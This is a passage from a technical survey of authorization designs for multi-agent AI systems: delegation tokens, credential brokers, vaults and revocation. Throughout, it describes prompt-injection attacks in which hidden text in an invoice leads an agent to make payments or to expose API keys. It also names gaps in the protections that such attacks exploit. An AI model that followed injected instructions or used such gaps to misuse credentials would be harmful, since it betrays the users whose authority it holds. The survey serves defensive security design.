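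Niyikiza lists five threats that AATs don't address:

- a malicious or compromised root issuer, which can sign a token for anything
- a compromised enforcement point, which can skip the checks
- an agent that makes unwanted calls within its constraints, or makes too many of them
- theft of a holder's private key, which gives the thief that token's authority until it expires
- theft of a model's weights or instructions, which may help an attacker predict or manipulate what the agent does

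Another limit in the draft's security discussion is that an agent in the middle of a chain can follow every rule and still help an attacker. If the finance agent may pay any approved supplier, a compromised version of it could derive a token that allows payment only to a dishonest supplier on the approved list. The payment service would accept this token because it is narrower than its parent.

The tool also has to interpret its arguments correctly. The enforcement point can confirm that `path` is `/data/q3-report.pdf`, but if the tool then opens a different file under that name, the token offers no protection.

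Under the recommended settings, a proof remains valid for about a minute, and someone who captures it could send the same call again. This may be harmless for reading a file, but for payments and other irreversible actions, the enforcement point must record the proofs it has accepted. If several enforcement points accept the same tokens, they must share that record or require each proof to name its destination, which the draft makes optional. The draft also provides no way to cancel individual tokens.

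### Madden's question about parent tokens

Neil Madden, whose slides on macaroons recommend them with some reservations, replied to Niyikiza's announcement the same day. Madden (2026) pointed out that adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the earlier signature, so the recipient can't go back to the broader version. Deriving an AAT removes nothing, and the parent token stays valid. Madden asked what would prevent the agent at the end of the chain from sending the root token back to the agent that started the chain.

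The question matters because AATs give more agents copies of broad tokens. The finance agent has to present the whole chain, so it needs a copy of the assistant's root token, which also covers the payment tool. With a macaroon, the finance agent would never receive the assistant's earlier signature.

Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an orchestrating agent often needs to give different tokens to several sub-agents while it continues to make calls itself. The caller must also sign with the private key of the token's holder, so a copy of a parent token is not enough to use it. Niyikiza agreed that AATs lack the macaroon property Madden described, and promised to add the comparison to the draft. As of October 2026, the latest draft was still the 15 June version.

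This answer deals with the finance agent calling the payment service directly, since the finance agent doesn't have the assistant's key, but it doesn't fully deal with Madden's case, in which the token goes back to an agent that does. Suppose the finance agent returns the root token to the assistant with a request to pay a supplier. If the assistant's software signs calls for any token that matches its key, the payment service will receive a valid chain and a valid proof, and the assistant will be a confused deputy. To prevent this, the assistant must choose the token itself, based on what Alice asked for.

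A thief who copies an AAT chain learns which tools and files it covers but cannot use any of them. Macaroons, by contrast, are bearer tokens by default, so anyone who copies one can use it.

This also affects how agents can send the tokens. One AAT usually takes 1 to 4 kilobytes, and many web servers and proxies reject headers longer than 4 to 8 kilobytes. Niyikiza therefore recommends putting the chain in the body of the request. A program may pass the body to its language model, which would be dangerous with a bearer token. With an AAT, the model could reveal details of the job but not a usable credential.

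### Authority, responsibility and trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes Delegation Capability Tokens, which are based on macaroons. According to Niyikiza's summary, the paper argues that each delegation should explicitly transfer authority, responsibility and trust, as well as limit what the recipient may do. Prakash notes that it is a position paper with no protocol or implementation.

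AATs transfer and limit authority. They cover responsibility only in part, because the chain shows which key signed each delegation, but the company has to work out which person or organisation controls that key. They don't represent trust at all, so an agent that has just attempted ten forbidden calls can use the same token for an eleventh, which will succeed if it is within the constraints.

### Two other drafts, with different ways to describe authority

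Two other IETF drafts use a chain of signed tokens, in which each token is tied to its holder's key and may grant no more than the one before it. One is the Agent Delegation Chain, which Asor, of Attenu, revised in September 2026. The other, *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, from Huawei (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), defines tokens for any OAuth client. Its uses include AI agents and an analytics company that reads a customer database.

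| | AAT | Agent Delegation Chain | Delegated Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | tool names, with constraints on each argument | operation names such as `invoices.read`, with separate limits | ordinary OAuth scopes or structured details |
| Rules for comparing limits | nine types, with a way to register more | six types, with a way to register more | left to each application for structured details |
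| What the caller signs | tool name and arguments | a DPoP proof | a DPoP proof |

Asor's operation names can end in a wildcard. A token for `invoices.*` covers `invoices.read` and `invoices.archive.search`, but not `invoicesold.read`. Wildcards keep tokens short, but they also cover operations that the company adds later. If the company adds `invoices.delete` to the document store, every existing token for `invoices.*` will permit deletion.

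A holder can add new kinds of limit to Asor's tokens at any step, as long as it keeps the existing ones. AATs are more restrictive because a child token must constrain the same arguments as its parent. Asor's limits apply to quantities such as the number of rows, and the service must be able to relate each quantity to the call.

Asor's tokens also have a subject field, so they can identify Alice. However, the verification steps don't check that the subject stays the same from parent to child. An agent could derive a token that names someone else, and the chain would still pass verification. Niyikiza left the field out because of this problem. Asor intends the two designs to converge.

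Li and colleagues leave more for others to define. Their draft doesn't cover how one client finds another's public key, how two clients agree on what to delegate, how to tie a chain to a particular task, or how to compare structured details. Two services could therefore disagree about whether "invoices from November" is narrower than "invoices from the fourth quarter". Niyikiza's comparison rules are meant to prevent such disagreements.

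### Recording why an agent delegated and what it did

Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens, which Prakash designed at the Indian School of Business, do more to record responsibility. The token is an ordinary signed token for a single step and a Biscuit token with extra rules for longer chains. Every delegation must include a reason, such as "summarise November's invoices", and a service must reject a token if that field is empty. When an agent finishes, it can add a final block that records a hash of the result, the cost and whether anyone checked the work.

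These records come from the agents themselves, so a dishonest finance agent can give a false reason or report a false cost. Its signature proves only that it made the statement. The delegating agent or an outside party can add a signed confirmation, but this is optional.

The tokens can also contain a spending limit, which applies to each token separately. If the assistant has a limit of 500 cents, it can give ten helpers valid tokens for 500 cents each, and together they can spend 5,000 cents. The software that runs the agents has to track the total.

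Prakash tested the design with 600 scripted attacks, 100 in each of six categories:

| Attack | Invocation-Bound tokens | Plain signed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool that the token doesn't permit | rejected | rejected |
| Present an expired token | rejected | rejected |
| Present a token that a different key signed | rejected | rejected |
| Alter the token | rejected | rejected |
| Delegate more times than allowed | rejected | accepted |
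| Delegate without giving a reason | rejected | accepted |

Each result was the same in all 100 attempts, so the 600 attempts are closer to six tests. The two failures of plain signed tokens are unsurprising, because those tokens have no rules about depth or reasons. The tests show that the software applies its own rules, but none involved a model that had read hostile text. Prakash also doesn't report how often the system refuses legitimate calls.

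The tokens added little delay in tests. Over a local web connection, the single-step token added 0.22 milliseconds to a call. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, delegating and checking the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2,750. Everything ran on one computer, so these figures don't reflect real network conditions. A token delegated five times was still under 2.5 kilobytes, small enough for most headers.

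Unlike AATs, these tokens don't require a new signature for each call, so someone who captures one can use it until it expires, unless the connection prevents this.

### Issuing a token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a Virginia Tech system of the same name that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. The agent never holds a broad token that it could misuse. With each call, the model outputs a purpose, such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine decides whether to issue a token for that call, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call on. In the sample policy for a bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once.

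The policy engine issues a token only if all of these are true:

1. The system has not already cut the agent off for suspicious behaviour.
2. The policy includes the tool.
3. Any protected argument, such as the recipient of a payment, appears in material that the policy trusts.
4. The policy allows the stated purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent has tokens for any steps that must come first, such as checking the balance.
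7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it outside.

The third condition addresses the dishonest supplier. If the account number appears only in the supplier's invoice, the policy engine refuses the payment, even though Alice is allowed to pay suppliers. If the number also appears in a trusted list of approved accounts, the payment can go ahead. This is less restrictive than full provenance tracking, which would block any payment whose details came from an invoice.

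The trust score comes closest of these designs to transferring trust, although it measures only recent behaviour. It starts at 0.8. Each refused or suspicious call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal call closes 1% of the gap to 1. An agent loses permission to change anything after two suspicious calls in a row, and all access after three. One refusal lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8, the score the sample policy requires for payments. A single mistaken refusal could therefore block legitimate payments for a long time.

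One agent can delegate a token to another in the same session, with a shorter lifetime, fewer permitted calls and less room for further delegation. The tool action and the resource must stay the same. If the finance agent has a token for the November folder, it can't narrow that token to one invoice for a helper, although an AAT would allow this.

### How AgentCap performed

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases and InjecAgent with 1,054. They ran each with two OpenAI models, with and without AgentCap:

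| | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without AgentCap | 45.63% | 33.23% | 23.24% | 11.95% |
| Successful attacks with AgentCap | 5.09% | 0% | 8.63% | 0% |
| User's task completed during attack, without AgentCap | 73.61% | 75.68% | 74.10% | 72.96% |
| User's task completed during attack, with AgentCap | 74.88% | 75.04% | 69.92% | 69.92% |
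| Drop in tasks completed when there was no attack | 3.1 points | 7.2 points | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

The paper gives no separate rate of false refusals, so the last row is the nearest measure. That row amounts to three and seven tasks out of 97 in AgentDojo, and two and one out of 51 in InjecAgent. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain some of these small differences.

Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o only tried to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or put the attacker's value in a field that the policy hadn't marked as untrusted. A company writing its own policy could easily leave similar gaps.

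The researchers wrote each AgentDojo policy from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then froze it before the tests. They didn't tailor the policies to the attacks, but they knew what legitimate users would ask for, whereas a company would have to anticipate its employees' requests. In Progent, an earlier system, the model writes a policy for each task. Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed only 59.64% of users' tasks under attack, against 74.88% for AgentCap. The gap may partly reflect that people wrote AgentCap's policies in advance, while a model wrote Progent's on the spot.

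The benchmark runs used all of AgentCap's checks together, so they don't show what the signed tokens contribute. With a single agent, the policy engine could in principle run the same checks and forward the call without a token. Tokens matter more when one agent delegates to another. In smaller scripted tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Suresh and Gao haven't yet tested attackers who adapt to the system.

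Typical delays were 0.07 milliseconds to issue a token, 0.08 to check one and 0.15 to check a chain with three levels.

### Asking for authority over A2A

An A2A agent can pause a task when it lacks authority, but the protocol doesn't specify which credential it should then receive. The agent that sent the task may not know which tools the receiving agent needs, so the two have to agree on what authority to grant.

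Prakash proposes that an agent publish its identity in a new field of its agent card, `aip_identity`, and that the caller put a token in the task's metadata under `aip_token`. The receiving agent would check the whole chain and could delegate further if the token allowed it. Agents could use these fields to deliver a token, but not to ask for one or propose different limits. Niyikiza doesn't specify how agents should send AATs, and Li and colleagues leave negotiation between clients outside their draft.

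With AATs, a negotiation over A2A could work like this:

1. The finance agent pauses the task and asks for `read_invoice` with the November folder as its argument.
2. The assistant compares this with what Alice asked for and derives a token.
3. The finance agent checks the chain and resumes the task.

A supplier can't influence the finance agent's request if the agent makes it before reading any invoices. But if the agent can ask again later, the supplier's text might lead it to request `create_payment` with a plausible reason. The assistant has that permission and could grant it, and the resulting chain would still satisfy all six invariants. The assistant should therefore base its decision on Alice's words and send any request for more authority to her.

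Some systems use a model to choose the permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several that select scopes by comparing each scope's meaning with the task, including one that then issues macaroons. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening a grant, but it can't correct one that was too broad from the start.

### Who proposes these tokens and what is in use

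Most of these designs are still proposals, and at least two come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject:

| Design | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuating Authorization Tokens | Tenuo, a vendor | individual IETF draft with a reference implementation |
| Agent Delegation Chain | Asor, of Attenu | individual IETF draft |
| Delegated Authorization | Huawei, a vendor | individual IETF draft |
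| Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens | Prakash, Indian School of Business | research paper with open-source code |
| AgentCap | Virginia Tech | research prototype |
| Delegation Capability Tokens | Google DeepMind | position paper without an implementation |

None of these papers or drafts describes use in production. Prakash's tokens provide identity for an agent platform called JamJet, but Prakash says nobody has yet tested them with real users or sustained traffic. Zhou and Zhang note that the MCP and A2A standards cover only endpoint authentication and broad scopes, so a company that wants any of these tokens has to add support to both its agents and its services.

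The IETF's OAuth working group has not adopted Niyikiza's draft, whose current version expires on 17 December 2026. The announcement of the draft included a question about whether the group considered the problem part of its work.

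## Keeping credentials out of the agent

A capability token works only with a service that can check it, and many services accept only an API key or an ordinary OAuth token. Suppose the document store is an older product that accepts only its own API key. Even if the finance agent held a valid grant for November's invoices, it would also need the key, because the store couldn't check the grant. The key opens every invoice in the company, so the grant's limits would have no effect.

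A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key so that the agent doesn't have to. The agent sends the broker a request and a grant. The broker checks that the grant permits the request, attaches the key, calls the store and returns the answer to the agent. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) calls this credential wrapping and lists its absence as one of seven gaps that existing standards leave for agents.

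### Why the agent's own software should not hold the key

A simpler protection is for the program around the model to hold the credentials and add them to the model's calls. This fails when the model can run code or read files on the same machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials. An injected instruction could expose them just by getting Claude to read its environment, and an attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

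Ordinary debugging can expose credentials too. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined skills, which are third-party packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities found, because agent frameworks feed a program's printed output into the model's context. Anyone who obtained the leaked credentials could use 89.6% of them immediately. In the context, a credential sits beside text from outsiders, and Chauhan and Revankar (2026) point out in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* that this gives an injected instruction a direct path to it.

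*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) treats any component that the model's output can steer as untrusted, including the agent's memory and the program that runs its tools. The credential and the program that uses it must stay outside these components.

### One call through a broker

In Sweeney's design, the broker gives the finance agent a signed delegation token. Leaving out some fields and using plain names, it might contain:

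```
{
  "iss": "company-broker",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-agent" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "cred_delegation",
    "provider": "document-store",
    "operations": ["invoices.read"],
    "resources": ["folder:2026-11"],
    "constraints": { "max_calls": 50 }
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<fingerprint of the finance agent's key>" },
  "credential_handle": "cred-81d2",
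  "exp": 1796118900
}
```

The `credential_handle` tells the broker which stored credential to use, but reveals nothing about it. When the finance agent reads an invoice, its model's context changes like this:

| Step | What happens | What the model's context contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant's request arrives. | Instructions, tool descriptions and the request to summarise November's invoices |
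| 2 | The model outputs a call to read invoice 0417. | The same, plus the call |
| 3 | The agent's program adds the delegation token and a DPoP proof, and sends everything to the broker. | No change |
| 4 | The broker verifies the token and the proof, and confirms that the token permits this operation. | No change |
| 5 | The broker finds the API key by its handle and calls the document store. | No change |
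| 6 | The store returns the invoice, and the broker passes it to the agent. | The same, plus the invoice, with any instruction the supplier hid in it |
| 7 | The model writes the summary. | The same, plus the summary |

The API key never enters the context or the agent's machine, but the agent still has the private key that signs its proofs. Sweeney's conclusion that a compromised agent has nothing to exfiltrate is therefore slightly too strong. A thief who copied the private key and the token could call the broker from another machine until the token expired, though only to do what the token permits. Sweeney recommends a token lifetime of 15 minutes and allows at most an hour.

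Sweeney also says the proof prevents reuse across operations. But the agent sends all its operations to a single address at the broker, so, as with MCP, the proof may not distinguish reading an invoice from deleting one. The check in step 4 therefore has to limit the operations.

The broker may eventually become unnecessary for some services. If the document store could read delegation details, Sweeney's broker would instead use token exchange to obtain a narrow token for the store, and the agent would call the store directly.

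### A reference instead of a token

*OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), a draft meant to complement A2A and MCP, sets a stricter rule. Its primary design goal is confinement, which means that no secret, temporary credential or backend identifier may reach the agent or its model. The agent sends only an abstract reference to a grant. For Alice's task, that could be `november-invoices`, which the broker would translate into the store's address, an account and a folder.

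The broker verifies the agent's signed identity credential and applies the company's policy. It then obtains a narrow credential for the service, performs the operation and returns the result. In Fane's example, the broker's own token for the service lasts five minutes. Brokers must refuse any request that no policy permits.

This resembles the protected memory of a capability-based operating system, because the agent can refer to a grant but never holds it. If `november-invoices` selects both the folder and the permission to read it, the agent can't pair the permission with another folder. That protection is lost if the reference selects only the document store and the agent supplies the folder name separately.

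Neither rule guarantees that the service's reply is harmless. The document store might return a temporary download link that works for anyone who has it, and the broker would then pass the agent a bearer credential. Yu and colleagues warn that replies can carry authority, and they let the operators of each deployment decide what the agent may receive.

Both proposals are individual IETF drafts from July 2026. Fane's reference broker issues tokens for services, but no implementation yet issues the protocol's identity tokens.

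### A vault in use

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent software still mostly handles secrets ad hoc. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service, is an exception. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that a developer creates a vault for each user, stores that user's credentials in it, and names the vault when starting a session. (The vault can also issue Workload Authorization Grants, according to Pogorelec, so that an agent can connect to an MCP server without a stored API key.)

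For calls to MCP servers, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the credential for that server from the vault and makes the call, so the program that runs the model never handles the credential.

Command-line tools and other programs often read an API key from an environment variable. For these, the vault puts a meaningless placeholder in the sandbox where the agent runs code. When a request leaves the sandbox for an approved host, the service replaces the placeholder with the real key.

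This works with existing software but has some gaps:

- Some programs use the key to compute a signature instead of sending it. They compute the signature from the placeholder, and the service rejects it.
- Replacement happens only on the way out. If a program exchanges the stored secret for a session token, that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.
- By default, the service replaces placeholders in the body of a request as well as in its headers. An injected instruction could have the agent save the placeholder as a note at an approved host. The note would then contain the real key, and the agent could read it back.

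Developers can close the last gap by allowing replacement only in headers, which Anthropic describes as the narrower setting. If they leave the list of approved hosts unrestricted, which Anthropic strongly recommends against, an attacker could have the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's own server, which would receive the real key.

### What brokers stopped in tests

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compared a local broker with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. It tested them with scripted prompts that tried to extract an API key, prompts that tried to use the key at a forbidden address, and legitimate requests. It repeated the tests with SSH, a protocol for running commands on other machines.

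| | Two systems with direct secrets | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key leaked | 100% of trials | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden use of a credential succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |
| Typical time for a web request, without a model | 0.160 milliseconds (direct call with no checks) | 0.309 milliseconds |

The first row is good evidence that a broker stops a model from revealing a key, although this result follows almost directly from the design, since the model never receives the key. The third row provides no evidence that the broker prevents misuse, because the systems without a broker did equally well.

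*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested whether code in a sandbox could find a secret held in a vault. The code found no secret in 20 environment variables, and none of 12 common credential files existed. The same code could still make an authenticated call to GitHub. All 16 probes in the study had the expected outcome.

As the successful GitHub call also illustrates, a broker lets attacker-controlled code make authenticated calls just as legitimate code can. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare system with a credential proxy beside each agent, says that an attacker who takes over an agent gets access to the proxy but not to the keys. This is an improvement because the attacker loses access to the proxy when the company shuts down the agent, while a stolen key can keep working long afterward.

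Until then, the attacker can make any call that the proxy allows. If the finance agent's grant covers payments, the supplier's instruction leads the agent to request a payment, and the broker attaches the credential and sends the request. Dantuluri and Sundi describe this as a case in which the agent is authorized but "the use is not intended."

### The broker as a deputy

The main objection to a broker is that it is itself a deputy, with far more authority than Hardy's compiler had. Because the broker holds the credentials, an attacker who gets it to act for the wrong party doesn't need to steal them. Sweeney's claim that keeping credentials from agents eliminates the confused-deputy attack surface "for credential theft" doesn't cover this kind of attack.

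A broker that holds everyone's credentials could be a confused deputy, as *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines the term, for every resource those credentials open. If Bob asks for another region's invoices, only the broker's check prevents the disclosure, because the API key that the document store receives carries none of the limits in Bob's grant. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example, in which a user permits one summary to go to one recipient, but the mail service receives only a general permission to send mail. The service can validate that permission correctly and still deliver the summary to the wrong person.

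*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's remark that a deputy "serves two masters" to agent software. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent read last. Both reach the broker through the same agent, as requests in the same format. The broker therefore has to base its decision on the grant and treat everything the agent writes as untrusted. On each request, it needs to do the following:

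| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Identify the caller from its connection or signature, not from a name in the request | One agent could use another agent's grants |
| Take the user and the credential from the grant, not from the agent's choice | A request for Bob could run on Alice's credential |
| Compare the operation, resource and arguments with the grant | A grant for November could open October's invoices |
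| Allow only the service's own address | The broker could send the key to an attacker's server |
| Build the outgoing request only from fields it has checked | The store could act on a field that the broker ignored |
| Count requests and refuse repeats | Someone could replay a payment |
| Remove credentials from the reply | The key could end up in the model's context |

Jin and colleagues implement most of these. CapSeal identifies the calling process through the operating system, so an agent can't pose as another. For web requests, it checks the method, host and path, rejects any authorization header the agent supplies, and can check the body against a fixed format. They reject the simpler design of a general proxy that attaches the key to whatever the agent sends, because the agent could then redirect or alter the request. For SSH, the broker confirms the identity of the remote machine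 and runs the approved command itself, because letting the agent sign its own connections would give it ambient authority.

Building the outgoing request is easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent's request contains the `folder` field twice, first with November and then with payroll. If the broker checks the first value and the store uses the second, the check passes and the store returns payroll records. Yu and colleagues require each operation to have a single fixed encoding and the broker's call to depend only on what the user authorized.

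If a developer attaches several vaults to a Claude Managed Agents session and more than one has a credential for the same server, the session uses the first match. With both Alice's and Bob's vaults attached, Bob's request could run on Alice's credential. Developers can avoid this by attaching only one user's vault to each session. In a session with several agents, the credentials are available to every agent whose definition lists the matching server, so an agent that reads web pages for the group should not list the document store.

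### Having the user approve the operation

SUDP, the protocol that Yu and colleagues propose, ties the credential's use to the user's approval of an exact operation. It works like this:

1. The finance agent proposes an operation, such as paying invoice 0417.
2. Alice's phone displays the recipient, the amount and everything else that affects what the payment does.
3. Alice approves with a passkey, a login key that stays on her device. The passkey signs the operation and also produces a key that unlocks her stored credentials.
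4. The broker checks the signature, unlocks the credentials, makes the payment and returns the result.

If the agent changes the recipient after Alice approves, the signature no longer matches. The broker cannot pay without her approval either, because it cannot unlock the credential. For routine work such as reading invoices, she can approve repeated use until a set time.

Yu and colleagues used public documentation to compare this with four existing vaults and proxies, and found that none tied a user's approval to a specific operation. Storing secrets in a vault is not enough if the agent can request them, and Yu and colleagues also judged that HashiCorp's published pattern for agents, which uses its Vault product, does not keep credentials from a compromised agent.

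A call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds in tests, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The tests simulated the passkey in software, so these times exclude the seconds Alice needs to read and approve a request. If she approves a payment to the dishonest supplier, the broker will make it. Frequent requests would make such a mistake more likely, and Yu and colleagues have not yet measured how users cope with them.

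### What a break-in would expose

An attacker who controlled a running broker like Sweeney's could take every user's API keys, OAuth tokens and refresh tokens. The limits in the agents' grants would not apply, because the broker enforces them. The document store's log would show only the API key, so the broker's own log would be the only record of which agent had made a request and for whom.

SUDP encrypts the broker's stored data, so an attacker who gets only that data cannot use it without a user's passkey. However, the broker decrypts all of a user's secrets to perform one approved operation, so malicious code running inside the broker at that moment could read them all. Yu and colleagues suggest running the broker in hardware that isolates its memory from the rest of the machine. Jin and colleagues propose the same for CapSeal, but they have not done this in their prototype, for which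 they assume that no attacker has full control of the computer.

A company can also limit the damage from a break-in by running several brokers, as long as each holds only the credentials its own agents need. The healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* runs a separate proxy for each agent, but every proxy holds all the credentials, so breaking into any one would expose every credential.

Going without a broker is often worse. Before that healthcare system added its proxies, an audit found keys in startup scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Agents that process text from strangers could reach those keys. A broker puts the keys in one place, which makes it a more valuable target, but it needs no language model and can be fairly small. The SUDP broker has about 4,500 lines of code. For services that accept only API keys, a broker with strict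 checks seems clearly better than giving the keys to agents. A broker that attaches a key to any request it receives still hides the key, but it does not reduce the confused-deputy problem.

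## Withdrawing authority that has been delegated

Alice may want to revoke her assistant's authority, which means cancelling it before the token expires. Revocation conflicts with the main advantage of signed tokens, which is that the document store can check one without contacting its issuer. A signature made at 09:30 is still valid at 09:35 even if Alice has revoked the token in between, so the store needs another way to check for revocation.

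Niyikiza's draft provides no way to cancel individual tokens, a limitation Niyikiza accepts as inherent in offline verification. In Sweeney's design, by contrast, a broker takes part in every delegation and every call, so it can stop an agent quickly, but no agent can work while the broker is down.

### Short lifetimes and call limits

The simplest way to withdraw delegated authority is to let tokens expire quickly. Niyikiza recommends that a root token last no longer than the whole task, and a leaf token no longer than a single tool call. A root token that lasts 24 hours gives its holder 24 hours of authority, however narrow its constraints are.

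Short-lived leaf tokens offer limited protection because the finance agent signs the helper's tokens itself. If the finance agent hasn't been notified of Alice's decision, or if an attacker controls it, it can keep signing new one-minute tokens until its own token expires. Token exchange avoids this problem, but every agent then has to contact the authorization server every minute.

The damage also depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that makes *v* calls a second with a token that has *t* seconds left can make *v* × *t* more calls. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes limiting the number of calls instead. After *n* calls the agent has to renew its credential, and the server refuses if someone has revoked it. Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls per tick, a unit of simulated time, and counted its calls after revocation:

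| Method | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Credential that lasts 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Agent checks for revocation every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Server notifies the agent, which takes 5 ticks | 500 |
| Credential limited to 50 calls | 50 |

These results follow from the formulas, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real services behave. In a second simulation, with slower agents and a delegation chain three levels deep, the call limit lost its advantage, allowing an average of 32.3 unauthorized calls, compared with 14.9 for notification and 29.9 for expiry.

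If a credential is limited to 50 calls, one call in 50 needs a renewal, and a limit of 10 raises that to one in ten. If several services accept the same credential, they have to share the count. Parakhin points out that an attacker can use the remaining calls for whatever does the most damage.

### Lists of revoked tokens

The store can also keep a list of revoked tokens. Web browsers have long had to detect revoked certificates, which identify websites, and there are two standard ways to do it. With a revocation list, the issuer publishes the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked, and the browser downloads the list periodically. With a status query, the browser checks a single certificate when needed.

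A status list for tokens can be compact. The issuer assigns each token one bit in the list and changes that bit to cancel the token, so a list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. A service that receives tokens can check them against a downloaded copy while the issuer is offline, but the copy is only as recent as the last download. If a download fails, the service has to either rely on its old copy or refuse all tokens.

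Revocation is harder when agents derive tokens for themselves, because the authorization server never learns that the helper's token exists and can't list it as revoked. However, the helper has to present the whole chain, so the server can list the root token and the store can reject every chain that starts with it. Niyikiza suggests that a companion document could define cascading revocation, in which cancelling a token also cancels everything derived from it. The service that receives the chain would enforce the rule, and the same agent's unrelated tokens would keep working.

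### Checking every link at each use

Anyone with the right key can check the signatures on AgentCap's tokens offline, but its gateway also looks up whether each token in the chain has been revoked. Suresh and Gao specify that the gateway repeats this lookup for every call rather than reusing an earlier result. They report that checking a three-level chain takes 0.15 milliseconds, so the lookup adds little delay when the revocation records are close by. The main drawback is that every call has to pass through a gateway with up-to-date records.

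In other systems, longer delegation chains can take more time to check. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes a prototype in which each additional level added about 14 milliseconds. That figure covers checks of signatures, scopes and expiry times, and the description does not mention a revocation check.

### A forwarder that the grantor can switch off

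Capability systems have an older remedy, which is for the grantor to make the capability useless. Miller and colleagues show that this is possible, though they agree that nobody can take a capability back. They use the term "irrevocability myth" for critics' frequent claim that nobody can revoke a capability because only its holder can give it up.

In Alice's case, the assistant would create two small linked programs, F and R, rather than share its own capability for the document store with the finance agent. F passes every message to R, and R passes it to the store. The assistant gives F to the finance agent and keeps R. To withdraw access, it tells R to stop, and R drops its reference to the store. The finance agent still has F, but messages sent through F no longer reach the store. If the finance agent has passed F to the helper, the helper loses access at the same moment, because both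 could reach the store only through F.

Redell described this method in 1974. It adds an extra step to every message, although the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS avoided most of that overhead by caching each forwarder's target.

The remedy works only where a program, the forwarder, can stand in for a resource. Miller and colleagues accept that capabilities cannot be revoked in systems where they work like copied keys, such as SPKI certificates. They had not heard of anyone building a forwarder for those certificates. Macaroons and Attenuating Authorization Tokens are like copied keys in that the holder presents them directly to the service. A credential broker does act as a forwarder, because the agent holds only a reference that the broker can stop accepting. As with any forwarder, all traffic has to go through the broker, and access ends if it fails.

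### Alice withdraws after five minutes

Suppose Alice's grant runs from 09:30 to 10:00, and she withdraws it at 09:35. The assistant has delegated to the finance agent, which has delegated to the helper, and the helper is calling the document store once a second. For the table, suppose also that her withdrawal reaches the authorization server, list or broker immediately.

| Scheme | Longest the helper can continue | Further calls | If the server, list or broker is unavailable |
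|---|---|---|---|
| Signed tokens that last until 10:00 | 25 minutes | 1,500 | work continues |
| One-minute tokens signed by the finance agent | 1 minute if the finance agent stops signing, otherwise 25 | 60 or 1,500 | work continues |
| Status list that the store downloads every five minutes | 5 minutes | 300 | the store trusts an old list or refuses |
| One-minute tokens from the authorization server | 1 minute | 60 | work stops within a minute |
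| Credential limited to 50 calls | 50 seconds | 50 | work stops within 50 calls |
| Sweeney's broker | 5 seconds | 5 | work stops at once |
| Check at each use, or a forwarder | until the next call | 0 | work stops at once |

The call limit looks good here because the helper is fast. A helper that made one call a minute could continue until 10:00.

Sweeney requires the broker to cancel the named token within one second and everything derived from it within five seconds. The broker must also refuse calls already in progress under a cancelled token and report how many tokens it cancelled. Sweeney recommends no more than five levels of delegation, partly because deeper chains leave many more tokens to cancel.

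One-minute tokens from the authorization server seem good enough for reading invoices. For payments, a check at each use seems worth the risk of an outage, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. No scheme can undo what happened before 09:35. As Parakhin notes, an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after it loses access.

### An agent with two sources of authority

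Cascading revocation is simple when each agent gets its authority from a single source. But suppose the company's auditors have their own agent, which has also given the helper permission to read November's invoices. If Alice's withdrawal cancels all authority held by the agents below her assistant, the helper loses access and the audit stops.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each party to every agent it has authorized. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, which they call a root. When someone withdraws a delegation *e* from the graph *G*, the agents that lose authority are

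reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

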